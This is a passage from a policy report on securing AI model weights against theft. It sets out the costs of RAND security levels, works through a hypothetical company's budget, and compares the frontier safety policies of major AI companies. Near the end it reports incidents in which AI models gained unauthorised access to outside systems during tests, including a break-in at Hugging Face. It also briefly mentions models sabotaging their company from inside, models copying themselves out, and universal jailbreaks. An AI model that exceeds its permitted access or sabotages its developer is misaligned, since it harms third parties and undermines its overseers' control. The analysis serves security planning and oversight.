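The range is probably on the low side for SL3. The ASL-3 standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and employees in general, but it left out sophisticated insider risk, which included anyone with lasting access to the systems that process the weights, and OC3 includes those people. A percentage can also mislead at a small company. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays. A company of 200 with 5 per cent of its staff in security has ten security staff, so keeping two on duty at all times would leave none of them free to build anything.

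A security team's experience matters as much as its size. For SL3, RAND wants a team that has dealt with advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers, often backed by states, who stay inside a network for a long time. For SL4, it wants a team that has more of this experience and can also discover zero-days. There seem to be no public figures for how many people with these skills AI companies could hire, or what they would cost.

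**Red teams** are hired or internal attackers who test a defence, and they need resources comparable to those of the attacker they imitate. For SL3, RAND asks for an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. RAND doesn't define "substantial", but on its own scale an OC3 operation can cost up to $1 million and an OC4 operation up to $10 million, so a $50,000 test is weak evidence that a defence would stop either. A red team can spend somewhat less than a real attacker because the company gives it information that the attacker would have to steal.

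A company can't fully simulate a state attacker just by spending more money. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises led by American intelligence and military cyber agencies, because commercial testers can't reproduce some of the techniques that states use. Without that help, a company can test many parts of an SL4 defence, but its evidence will be weakest on how well the defence stops a state's strongest attacks.

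Independent audits add a smaller cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, with "very high uncertainty", the price of reviewing an AI company's safety and security practices at four levels of assurance. The most basic review might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more. The top two levels, which need continuous access, could cost several million dollars a year.

**Lost research speed** may outweigh any of these, though it is not billed. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At SL5, Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and signed code to run in the enclaves, so researchers could no longer code interactively there by typing a command, looking at the result and trying another.

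Software is another burden, because RAND's SL5 list restricts a company to programs that it wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. The essay *Implications of the AI Security Gap* gives a long list of programs that researchers at a leading company probably use, many of them maintained by independent developers in their spare time. The list and its length are both guesses. To comply with SL5, the company would have to stop using these programs or divert engineers to rebuild them. No company seems to have published a measurement of how much any security level slows its research.

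**Authority to refuse** costs more to use than a budget suggests. The security team needs its SL4 veto most during an attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an intruder. If an analyst suspects a break-in at three in the morning, shutting down a training cluster may waste millions of dollars, and an analyst who needs a vice president's permission to do it will probably wait.

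Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy made the designated officer responsible for approving relevant training and deployment decisions and for overseeing whether the policy had enough resources. The company also promised to prepare its staff for possible pauses. These measures are sensible, but a record of decisions in which security staff stopped something and management supported them is a better sign of real authority.

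### Years of construction

Some security measures need time as well as money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts hardware supply chains and secure facilities among those that would likely take years.

The facilities described in the SL5 draft standard show why resources must match the chosen level. Thiergart and colleagues base them on the American rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, generally without windows. Shielding stops radio signals from escaping, and separate power equipment prevents outsiders from learning about the computations by monitoring the electricity supply. Every entrance has a pair of interlocking doors. A company could fit some of this into an existing building, but Thiergart and colleagues want as much of the shielding as possible designed in before construction.

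The buildings also need staff. Only people at the highest of five vetting levels may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. If a room is in use around the clock, filling those two posts takes about ten people per site, not counting researchers.

The only public cost estimate for SL5 seems to be Nevo's, which is that full-scale facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". Nevo imagines the government owning these facilities and running them with private partners, after small pilot sites had tested the technology. The estimate is for whole facilities, so it probably includes a lot of spending that an ordinary AI data centre would also need. IAPS found that companies building data centres in the United States were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so tens of billions is large but not unimaginable.

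The extra cost of security would be a more useful number. A developer could estimate it by starting with a model such as Epoch AI's *AI Datacenter Cost Breakdown*, which lists separate costs for servers, networking and construction, and then pricing the same building with and without the SL5 features. Nobody appears to have published that difference.

Nobody appears to have published a price for SL4 either. This is a serious gap, because a developer with a model like Pennard's has to decide whether to pay for SL4.

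### Pennard prices its choice

Pennard needs an SL3 defence for its production model and an SL4 defence for its research model. Its 40 security staff make up 4 per cent of the company's workforce, just under Anthropic's range for ASL-3. The security chief estimates what the missing items will cost over two years. The red team figures use RAND's ceilings for OC3 and OC4 operations, and the audit figure uses the second level in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The other figures are invented.

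| For | Item | Assumption | Two-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 30 more security staff | $400,000 each per year | $24 million |
| SL3 | Central storage and restricted interfaces | Covers both models | $8 million |
| SL3 | Supplier checks, staff screening, and moving the hospital group to the API | One programme | $6 million |
| SL3 | Red team | $1 million per year | $2 million |
| SL4 | 20 specialists in state attackers | $600,000 each per year | $24 million |
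| SL4 | Isolated cluster with specialised hardware | Research model only | $50 million |
| SL4 | Red team | $10 million per year | $20 million |
| SL4 | Independent audit | $1 million per year | $2 million |
| SL4 | Slower research | 10% of a $300 million yearly budget, in the second year only | $30 million |

SL3 costs $40 million. SL4 costs another $126 million, made up of $96 million in cash and $30 million in lost research. The new SL3 staff would bring the security team to about 7 per cent of the company.

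The board approves $60 million, which is enough to complete SL3 within twelve months and leaves $20 million for SL4. The chief follows RAND's middle course and spends the $20 million on the items that take longest: $14 million to design the isolated cluster and put down a deposit on its hardware, and $6 million for the first five specialists. The remaining $76 million needed for SL4 is unfunded.

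The funded level for the research model is therefore OC3. The deposit doesn't raise it, because Pennard hasn't paid for the rest of SL4. Even OC3 is uncertain, because SL3 will use up the whole $60 million if it costs 50% more than the chief expects. So Pennard pays the deposit in instalments, which lets it protect the basic controls if their price rises but risks losing its place in the hardware queue.

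### Five options for the shortfall

**Paying for the rest** would cost $76 million in cash and probably slow research. It is the only option that leads directly to an SL4 defence, but the hardware would still take two years to arrive. Several foreign agencies may want the model now, so Pennard needs something else in the meantime.

**Delaying** the next round of training until Pennard's defences catch up would stop the problem from growing. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* puts the cost of starting a 100-megawatt American data centre one year late at more than $500 million over the centre's life, or more than 5 per cent of its total value. If Pennard's cluster uses 10 megawatts and the cost scales in proportion, a one-year delay would cost more than $50 million, and a two-year delay would cost more than the missing $76 million.

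That estimate is probably too high for Pennard. It applies to a data centre that earns nothing while it waits, but Pennard could use the cluster to train less sensitive models. Delay also would not protect the research model that already exists. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not protect a model adequately even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights and pause the training of any model with similar or greater abilities. Anthropic expected to need such strong restrictions only rarely.

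**Reducing exposure** is the cheapest way to lower the risk quickly. If the research model's final weights, late snapshots and compressed version each gave an attacker an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the overall chance would be 27 per cent. Keeping only one would cut it to 10 per cent. Pennard can delete the compressed version immediately. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that snapshots let a developer recover a long training run after a failure, so Pennard can delete those once it no longer needs to resume the run.

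Pennard could then move the remaining copy to a small isolated network, let only 15 people use it, and turn it on only for approved experiments. Anthropic's policy gave a single-purpose isolated network as an example of an interim measure, but only if the network met the full ASL-3 standard, and Pennard should apply the same condition. Isolation would make remote attacks much harder, but an agency could still pressure one of the 15 people, so Pennard can't call this an OC4 defence without evidence that it stops OC4 operations.

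**Help from the state** could include things Pennard can't buy, such as intelligence about spies or a security test by people who carry out spying operations. RAND describes four models for governing AI security. Three would make companies comply with standards, through a regulator, a federal authorisation programme or an industry consortium. The fourth relies on self-regulation but includes shared intelligence and technical expertise, so it would give Pennard the most direct help. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a certain security level, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. *Special Compute Zones*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls for a partnership between the federal government and industry to improve AI security.

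Most of this is still only proposed. Nevo suggests that pilot facilities could serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be sensitive after training. Pennard needs such a shelter, but it can't use one that is only proposed. Existing agencies may also have little capacity to spare. According to IFP, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had an operating budget of $15 million and needed at least $84 million a year for its assigned work on AI readiness. Pennard should ask for help, but it shouldn't include any in its plan until an agency has agreed to provide it.

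**Claiming only OC3** costs nothing and makes no difference to an attacker, but it prevents the board from approving a more dangerous model in the belief that an OC4 defence exists, and it stops customers from relying on one. Pennard should do this whichever other options it chooses.

The board decides to combine several of them. Pennard will reduce the copies and the access list this month, complete SL3, continue with the slow SL4 items, and postpone the next training round until a red team has tested the SL3 controls. It will ask the government for help and return to the missing $76 million at the next quarterly review. Until the SL3 controls arrive and pass their tests, Pennard can say that it has funded a defence against OC3 and when it expects to complete it, but not that the defence is in place.

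## Which attackers do AI companies say they can stop?

Pennard's board knows what it has paid for, so the company can word its claim exactly. Anyone outside a real company has to start from its frontier safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, compares twelve of these policies and lists model weight security among their common elements.

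Two policies can name the same attacker but differ in how firmly they commit the company to stopping it. "We will protect these weights against criminal groups" is a commitment, which the company breaks if the protection is missing. "We aim to" sets a goal, which the company can miss without breaking a promise. "The industry should" makes a recommendation, which may not bind even the company that wrote it. The model ability that triggers each level also matters, because a company that promises SL4 does not have to provide it until a model reaches the trigger.

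Most of these policies are voluntary, but some legal duties now apply too. Signatories to the EU's code of practice "define a goal that specifies the threat actors" their security is meant to stop, according to a measure reproduced by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, which includes the protection of weights, and kept its older policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be.

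### Anthropic's list of attackers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the easiest to trace, because the company publishes old versions and a log of changes. In the first version (September 2023), Anthropic promised that its ASL-3 security would make theft by non-state attackers unlikely and theft by states very expensive. In version 2.0 (October 2024), it replaced many specific controls with a description of the result it wanted and specified which attackers the standard covered.

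By version 2.2, the standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It also covered state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It left out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days.

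Like RAND's scale, this list separates operations by how hard the attacker tries. A state's untargeted attacks rank at OC2 or below, while an attack it designs against Anthropic is probably OC4. So for attackers outside the company, ASL-3 matches OC3 fairly closely.

The main trigger for ASL-3 was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Another trigger was a model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

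### The change of May 2025

Anthropic widened its list of excluded attackers on 14 May 2025. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign agency. In version 2.2 it excluded every state-compromised insider and every sophisticated insider. Anthropic (2026) describes this change as a "minor revision" to a footnote.

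Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, so the change was larger than the word suggests. The term included anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover an engineer with that access, even one with no skill at theft.

In its log of changes, Anthropic gives separate reasons for the two kinds of dangerous model. For weapons, the company worried mainly about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought few employees could steal a model, so employees did not add much to the risk. For AI research, it worried mainly about models that sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the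 weights.

The argument about AI research is reasonable, though a thief could also use a stolen model to do research. The argument about weapons is weaker, because it applies equally to thefts that Anthropic still promised to prevent. The standard covered terrorist organisations that hack in from outside. If an employee sells the weights to the same organisation, it ends up with the same model, and a jailbreak is equally likely in both cases. Either kind of thief could also publish the weights, giving many people an unguarded copy.

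The small number of employees is less reassuring than it seems. If 50 people had the necessary access and each had a 0.2 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a given year (both invented figures), the chance of at least one theft that year would be nearly 10 per cent.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to its Claude Opus 4 model on 22 May, eight days after the change. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that Anthropic had lowered the bar at the last minute to meet it. He also pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how many employees had access to "systems that process model weights", and that the phrase might cover a large share of the technical staff.

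Anthropic may still have had good defences against these insiders. Its October 2024 plans, which it called non-binding, included research tools that don't give direct access to the weights, approval by several people for temporary access, fake weights to catch intruders, and tests that simulate an insider attack. But after May 2025, the ASL-3 label no longer meant that Anthropic had promised to stop a dishonest engineer with access, so ASL-3 no longer covered the whole of OC3.

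### Plans for the company, recommendations for everyone

Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It now separates what it expects to do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

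The table gives the security measures in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Model ability | Anthropic's plan for itself | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for a wider set of uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
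| Fully automates AI research, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Finish ambitious "moonshot" security research; log all critical development work and search the logs for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4, and controls on even the most privileged insiders |

Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation for the least dangerous of these abilities, but doesn't guarantee it. It doesn't say it expects to do so for either of the abilities that call for SL4. For automated research, it expects only to "lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk. Anthropic therefore considers SL4 necessary for some future models but doesn't promise to have it when they arrive.

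The February rewrite weakened version 2.2's promise to secure any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress against theft by state-level adversaries. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*.

SL4 is still a commitment in one narrow case. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that automates AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Separately, if every competitor with such a model already has strong protections, Anthropic promises to match them or wait. Both commitments require detailed knowledge of other companies, and Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether they apply. It can also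 choose to pause in other circumstances, as it did when it delayed its next model in November.

The stated aim of Anthropic's recommendation seems to call for more than the SL4 it recommends. Anthropic wants developers to show that no team, "including those backed by top-tier states", becomes significantly more dangerous by stealing a model that automates AI research. But SL4 doesn't cover OC5 operations, and this kind of model is the most likely to attract them.

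Anthropic also says that organisations bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. This advice is risky because a state could follow every safety rule and still want a rival's model for economic or military reasons. The IAEA's warning against excluding a capable adversary for lack of an obvious motive also applies here.

None of the five changes in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy altered which attackers are in scope. One revised the definition of automated research. Another allows Anthropic to show its complete risk assessments to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, because some details may be too sensitive to share more widely. The current text no longer lists the attackers ASL-3 was designed to stop, so readers have to look in an older document. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3"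 for its existing protections, but it no longer wants to define future levels by lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid".

### Google's Security Level 2+

Google ties its levels directly to RAND's scale. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) covers the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. For each dangerous capability, the framework gives the minimum security that Google thinks the whole field should apply.

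Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This level, which is not one of RAND's, takes SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The measures may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, a round-the-clock response team, and testers who imitate advanced attackers.

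OC3 covers insiders and well-resourced criminals, so the "+" refers to measures against these attackers, without a claim that the measures will stop them. Google confirms this by arguing that the people who would gain most from a model that helps with weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to attempt a theft at the level of an OC3 group.

That argument holds only if the group that steals a model is also the one that uses it, but a gang could sell a stolen model to a group that could not have broken into Google itself. Well-resourced terrorist organisations, which are also in OC3, could steal a model and use it themselves.

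For cyberattacks, Google accepts that "well-resourced state actors" might want the model. It still recommends only Level 2+, because defenders could use AI to protect themselves after a theft and stronger security would slow innovation. The first reason is fair, since a stolen hacking tool does less harm once its targets have fixed their software. But because Google also considers innovation when it chooses the level, readers can't tell whether the model warrants only Level 2+ or whether Google thinks anything higher would slow innovation too much.

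Google recommends more for models that speed up AI research:

- **SL3** for a model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Google doesn't go higher because it expects the acceleration to come from whole systems of models and workflows, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief.
- **SL4** for a model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google warns that a thief with enough computing power could quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities. It thinks that "exceptional security" is worth the cost here, but says the whole field has to adopt it.

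Google uses RAND's levels to describe aims and principles, so "security level 3" means security generally aligned with RAND's goal for SL3, and some of the controls on RAND's list may be missing. This is a legitimate use of the scale, because RAND describes its lists as guidance. But an outsider can't check the claim by looking for a missing control, and has to ask for test results instead.

Google also doesn't always have to meet these levels. It will accept the risk of a model if the security reaches the recommended level, or if it judges the existing security adequate for another reason, such as, in its own example, matching what other companies apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google says its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, which could well be true, but it hasn't promised that.

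### The argument from competitors

Google and Anthropic both argue that high security does little good if only one company adopts it. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose three companies have equally capable models and each has a 30 per cent chance of losing its weights this year. If the chances are independent, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one model is stolen. If one company cuts its chance to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one theft falls only to 53 per cent, compared with 14 per cent if all three do. The lone company's effort would help even less if an attacker could identify the weakest company and target it.

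The argument only works when the models are similar. If one company's model can do something dangerous that the others can't, its theft does new harm, and rivals' poor security doesn't excuse the company's own. Anthropic allows for this by keeping its commitment when it has a clear lead. Google partly does so by comparing models with similar capabilities.

The comparison also becomes circular if each company considers its security adequate because it matches the others. None of them then has a reason to improve, even if the same gang could steal all of their weights. A company that relies on this argument should say what security level its model would warrant if its competitors were careful. Anthropic and Google both give such a level for automated AI research.

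### OpenAI promises controls

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (2025), sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for models that could help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or improve AI systems. A model reaches High if, for example, it can help a novice create a known biological threat or can automate a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target.

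At High, OpenAI says it "will require" security practices including layered defences, tight limits on access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call at all hours, simulated attacks and outside audits. This commitment is firmer than Google's recommendations, but OpenAI describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries", which covers everyone from an amateur to an intelligence agency.

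An auditor can check every item on such a list and still not know which attackers it would stop. OpenAI also refers to general standards such as ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-53, some of whose assumptions don't hold in AI data centres. Most items on the list resemble RAND's SL2, and a few, such as approval by several people, resemble SL3, so OC2 seems the nearest attacker category. OpenAI's actual defences could be considerably better than its published list. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, asks OpenAI to discuss, as Anthropic's policy did, "which threats and actors you plan to be robust to" and which it does not.

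Version 2 sets no security standard for a Critical model. Instead, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This would be a very strong commitment if outsiders could tell when OpenAI had met it. But OpenAI writes the standard itself, and version 2 doesn't identify the attackers the standard must stop, so a modest upgrade could satisfy the wording.

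The rule soon became relevant when, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had begun to add isolated test environments, more monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption of weights, and it paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

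Such a model would be obviously useful to an intelligence agency, so it probably warrants protection against OC4. The measures that Help Net Security lists would help against many attackers, but customers can't tell from them whether OpenAI had intelligence agencies or criminal gangs in mind.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI also promised to introduce security safeguards earlier in development and to strengthen them when it scales up the later stages of training. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by early December, so version 2 is still the version to assess.

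OpenAI also has a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets the Californian law and the EU code. It describes encryption, monitoring, detailed logs and approval by several people for unreleased weights. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

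These four companies' 2025 policies cover security more briefly. Microsoft's comes closest to RAND's scale. For models with a high-risk capability, Microsoft promised security against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, wording that nearly matches the title of OC3. As written, this covers more than ASL-3 does, because it includes insiders and doesn't exclude those with access to the weights. For models with a critical-risk capability, Microsoft promised its strongest safeguards but acknowledged that the required practices needed more work.

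In August 2025, xAI said its security was sufficient to prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. This is a stronger claim than a goal because it describes current security, and outsiders could reasonably ask for the tests that support it. The phrase suggests OC3, but it's unclear whether xAI counts its own employees as non-state actors.

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework, from July 2025, restricts access to high-risk models and calls for protection against hacking, but it doesn't name an attacker. For critical-risk models, it limits the protection to what is technically feasible and commercially practicable. A company can satisfy that wording with almost any level of security, since it decides what is practicable. Amazon promised measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights of models that cross its critical thresholds. It described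 its cloud security in some detail but didn't say which attackers those measures should stop.

### Is a narrower promise more honest?

Suppose Pennard has promised to protect its research model against criminal groups and insiders. A review then finds that 15 engineers could copy the weights without anyone noticing. Narrowing the promise to criminal groups would be more honest, in that customers would have a more accurate description of the defence, but it would not change how safe the weights are.

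Narrowing the promise can still do harm. If Pennard's policy forbids the release of a dangerous model until the promised security is in place, the broader promise would have forced it to either fix the problem or hold the model back. Under the narrower promise, it can release the model without fixing the problem. It is also under less pressure to budget for security. Anthropic calls this kind of pressure a "forcing function" and counts it among the past successes of its policy.

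The company's explanation for the change matters a great deal. Pennard could write that 15 engineers can copy the weights, that such a theft would be serious, and that the fix will take until June. Customers would then see that the warranted level is above the achieved one. If Pennard instead wrote that the model doesn't warrant protection against those engineers, it would lower the stated and warranted levels together, and customers would no longer see a gap. This is fine if the new assessment is right, but the assessment needs much better evidence than an admission of weakness does, because the company benefits from its conclusion.

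In May 2025 Anthropic kept the name ASL-3 but removed a group of attackers from it, arguing that its models didn't warrant protection against them. Its reasoning about weapons doesn't justify treating insiders and outsiders differently, so this change looks more like a weaker promise than a more honest one. In February 2026 it gave up a larger commitment but kept SL4 in the policy as the recommended security for its most dangerous future models. The public lost protection, since a company can ignore a recommendation, but readers can at least see how far the promise falls short. It would be better still if Anthropic listed the attackers it doesn't expect its present defences to stop.

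A company that can't meet a promise shouldn't leave it in place just to maintain pressure on itself, because its customers and board may rely on the promise. It can keep most of the pressure by publishing the higher attacker level as a target instead.

The table below matches each policy to the nearest category on RAND's scale. Where a company cites a RAND security level, the match counts as the company's own. The other matches are inferences from the attackers or controls the company mentions, and they describe what it has written, not how good its defences are.

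| Policy | Models it applies to | Wording | Nearest category | Whose mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Help novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Commitment to maintain or improve | OC3 for outsiders; excludes insiders with access to the weights | Inferred from version 2.2 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Help develop new weapons, or automate AI research | Recommendation; a commitment only in certain competitive situations | OC4 | Company's own |
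| Google, Level 2+ | Help with mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Recommendation | OC2, with some measures against OC3 | Company's own for OC2; the rest inferred |
| Google, SL3 | Substantially accelerate AI progress | Recommendation | OC3 | Company's own |
| Google, SL4 | Fully automate AI research teams | Recommendation to the whole field | OC4 | Company's own |
| OpenAI, High | Help novices make known weapons, automate cyberattacks, or greatly assist AI researchers | Commitment to a list of controls | OC2, with some controls from SL3 | Inferred |
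| OpenAI, Critical | Go well beyond High, as Astra does in cybersecurity | Commitment to halt until a standard exists | None given | None possible |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Have a high-risk capability | Commitment | OC3 | Inferred |
| xAI, 2025 | Its models in general | Claim about present security | OC3 for outsiders; insiders unclear | Inferred |
| Meta, 2025 | Have a high-risk or critical-risk capability | Commitment, qualified by practicability for critical risk | None given | None possible |
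| Amazon, 2025 | Cross a critical capability threshold | Commitment to security measures | None given | None possible |

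## Do AI companies fund the defences their threat models call for?

Outsiders have to infer an AI company's funded level because companies publish few security budgets, staffing figures or test results. Anthropic's old estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of its employees would do security work is a rare exception. The table ranks the available evidence, which varies widely in quality, from strongest to weakest.

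| Evidence | What an outsider can learn from it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| A test by attackers of known strength | The achieved level | Very little |
| A budget with staff numbers, contracts and delivery dates | The funded level | Very little |
| Other work that a company paused or delayed for security | That the company paid something, and usually that it had found a gap | Several company posts from 2026 |
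| Progress towards dated goals | Which projects have people working on them | Anthropic's roadmap |
| Written policies, and outsiders' grades of them | The stated level | Policies from about a dozen companies |
| No reported theft | Very little about capable attackers | The public record |

Paused work is stronger evidence than a policy because a company loses much more time and money by pausing work than by writing a policy. But the companies wrote the accounts of their own pauses, so readers can't check many of the details.

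### Grades for documents

The most detailed outside grades for security come from the organisation SaferAI. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared 12 companies' policies with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scored 0 per cent on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. Commitments worded "we may" scored lower than those worded "we will". One researcher scored the security criteria first, and others checked the scores for consistency.

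For containment, which covers measures against theft and against a model copying itself out of the company's systems, Amazon scored 74 per cent and Microsoft 49. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40, Meta scored 10, and xAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 0. Amazon came first largely because it gave nearly three pages of details, such as its encryption standards. xAI made one of the boldest claims about its present security, but the researchers found that all it had said about its containment measures was that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

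The companies rank differently on a separate criterion, which rates how well a policy describes the security required at each level of danger. Meta scored 75 per cent and OpenAI 10. Meta's policy set a goal but included few measures to reach it, while OpenAI's listed measures without a clear goal. An outsider needs both to judge whether the planned spending is enough. G42, an Emirati company, scored highest at 90 per cent, but SaferAI had helped write its policy, as the study discloses.

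The companies' policies were weakest on evidence that their measures work. Amazon scored 50 per cent for checking some of its measures mathematically. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 25 per cent for testing theirs, and the other eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial outside verification, and each scored 25 per cent for it.

All these grades measure what a company's policy says, not how well the company defends its models, so a company with excellent security and a short policy would score low, while one that ignored a well-written policy would score high. The study gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its policy committed it to sharing evaluation results. The researchers also checked only whether a policy included a process, not whether the process was good. They graded version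 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more recent but less useful for this question, because its 37 indicators fall into six domains, none of them devoted to security. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven reviewers graded nine companies on public data and information from the companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* lists the top scores, out of 4, as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, so a low grade may partly reflect a company's failure to respond.

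Graders can also reach very different results. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent overall and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the policies, gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. A customer can't use either set of scores to work out which company's weights are harder to steal.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave up for security

In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both described security work that had displaced other work. In early April, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other projects, including research, where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left training work to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria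 before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Some of this work directly addresses theft. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

This effort was not a response to the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because it came first. Anthropic had already concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses", partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. In this report's terms, the company had found that its warranted level was rising faster than its achieved level.

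If each of the 150 engineers cost $400,000 a year and spent three months on the work (both figures are invented), Anthropic used roughly $15 million of labour, not counting the cost of delaying products. This is a serious expense, but it was temporary. Borrowed engineers can retire old systems and close unused accounts, but somebody has to watch the new alerts after they leave. Product engineers are also a poor substitute for specialists in state attackers.

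OpenAI's slowdown came after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in.

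On 7 August, OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. The pause implied that some work on a model with possibly critical abilities had been running under weaker controls than OpenAI now thought necessary. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra projects still hadn't resumed. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the stricter standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". According to OpenAI, its large training run restarted on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place.

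OpenAI also published an estimate that its new monitoring of models' reasoning and actions uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, monitoring would add about $20 million to every $100 million spent on running the models. Such figures are rare, and this one covers only one safeguard, but it suggests that strong controls can be expensive to run.

### Containing a model and keeping out a thief

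The summer's incidents involved models reaching outside systems, which is a different problem from weight theft. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents it disclosed on 30 July. They happened in a third party's test environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of it.

Some defences work against both a misbehaving model and a thief. Blocking outgoing network traffic can stop a model from attacking a stranger's website and a thief from sending the weights abroad. Having fewer standing accounts leaves both with fewer logins to misuse. Other measures help with only one problem. Anthropic now wants every test prompt to state which systems are off limits, but this won't deter a spy. Staff screening and shielded buildings protect the weights without doing much to control a model. A company could therefore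 spend heavily on containment and still be unable to stop a dishonest engineer.

Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence in these tests, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, but Anthropic was describing its test environments, and the model weights may have had more layers of defence.

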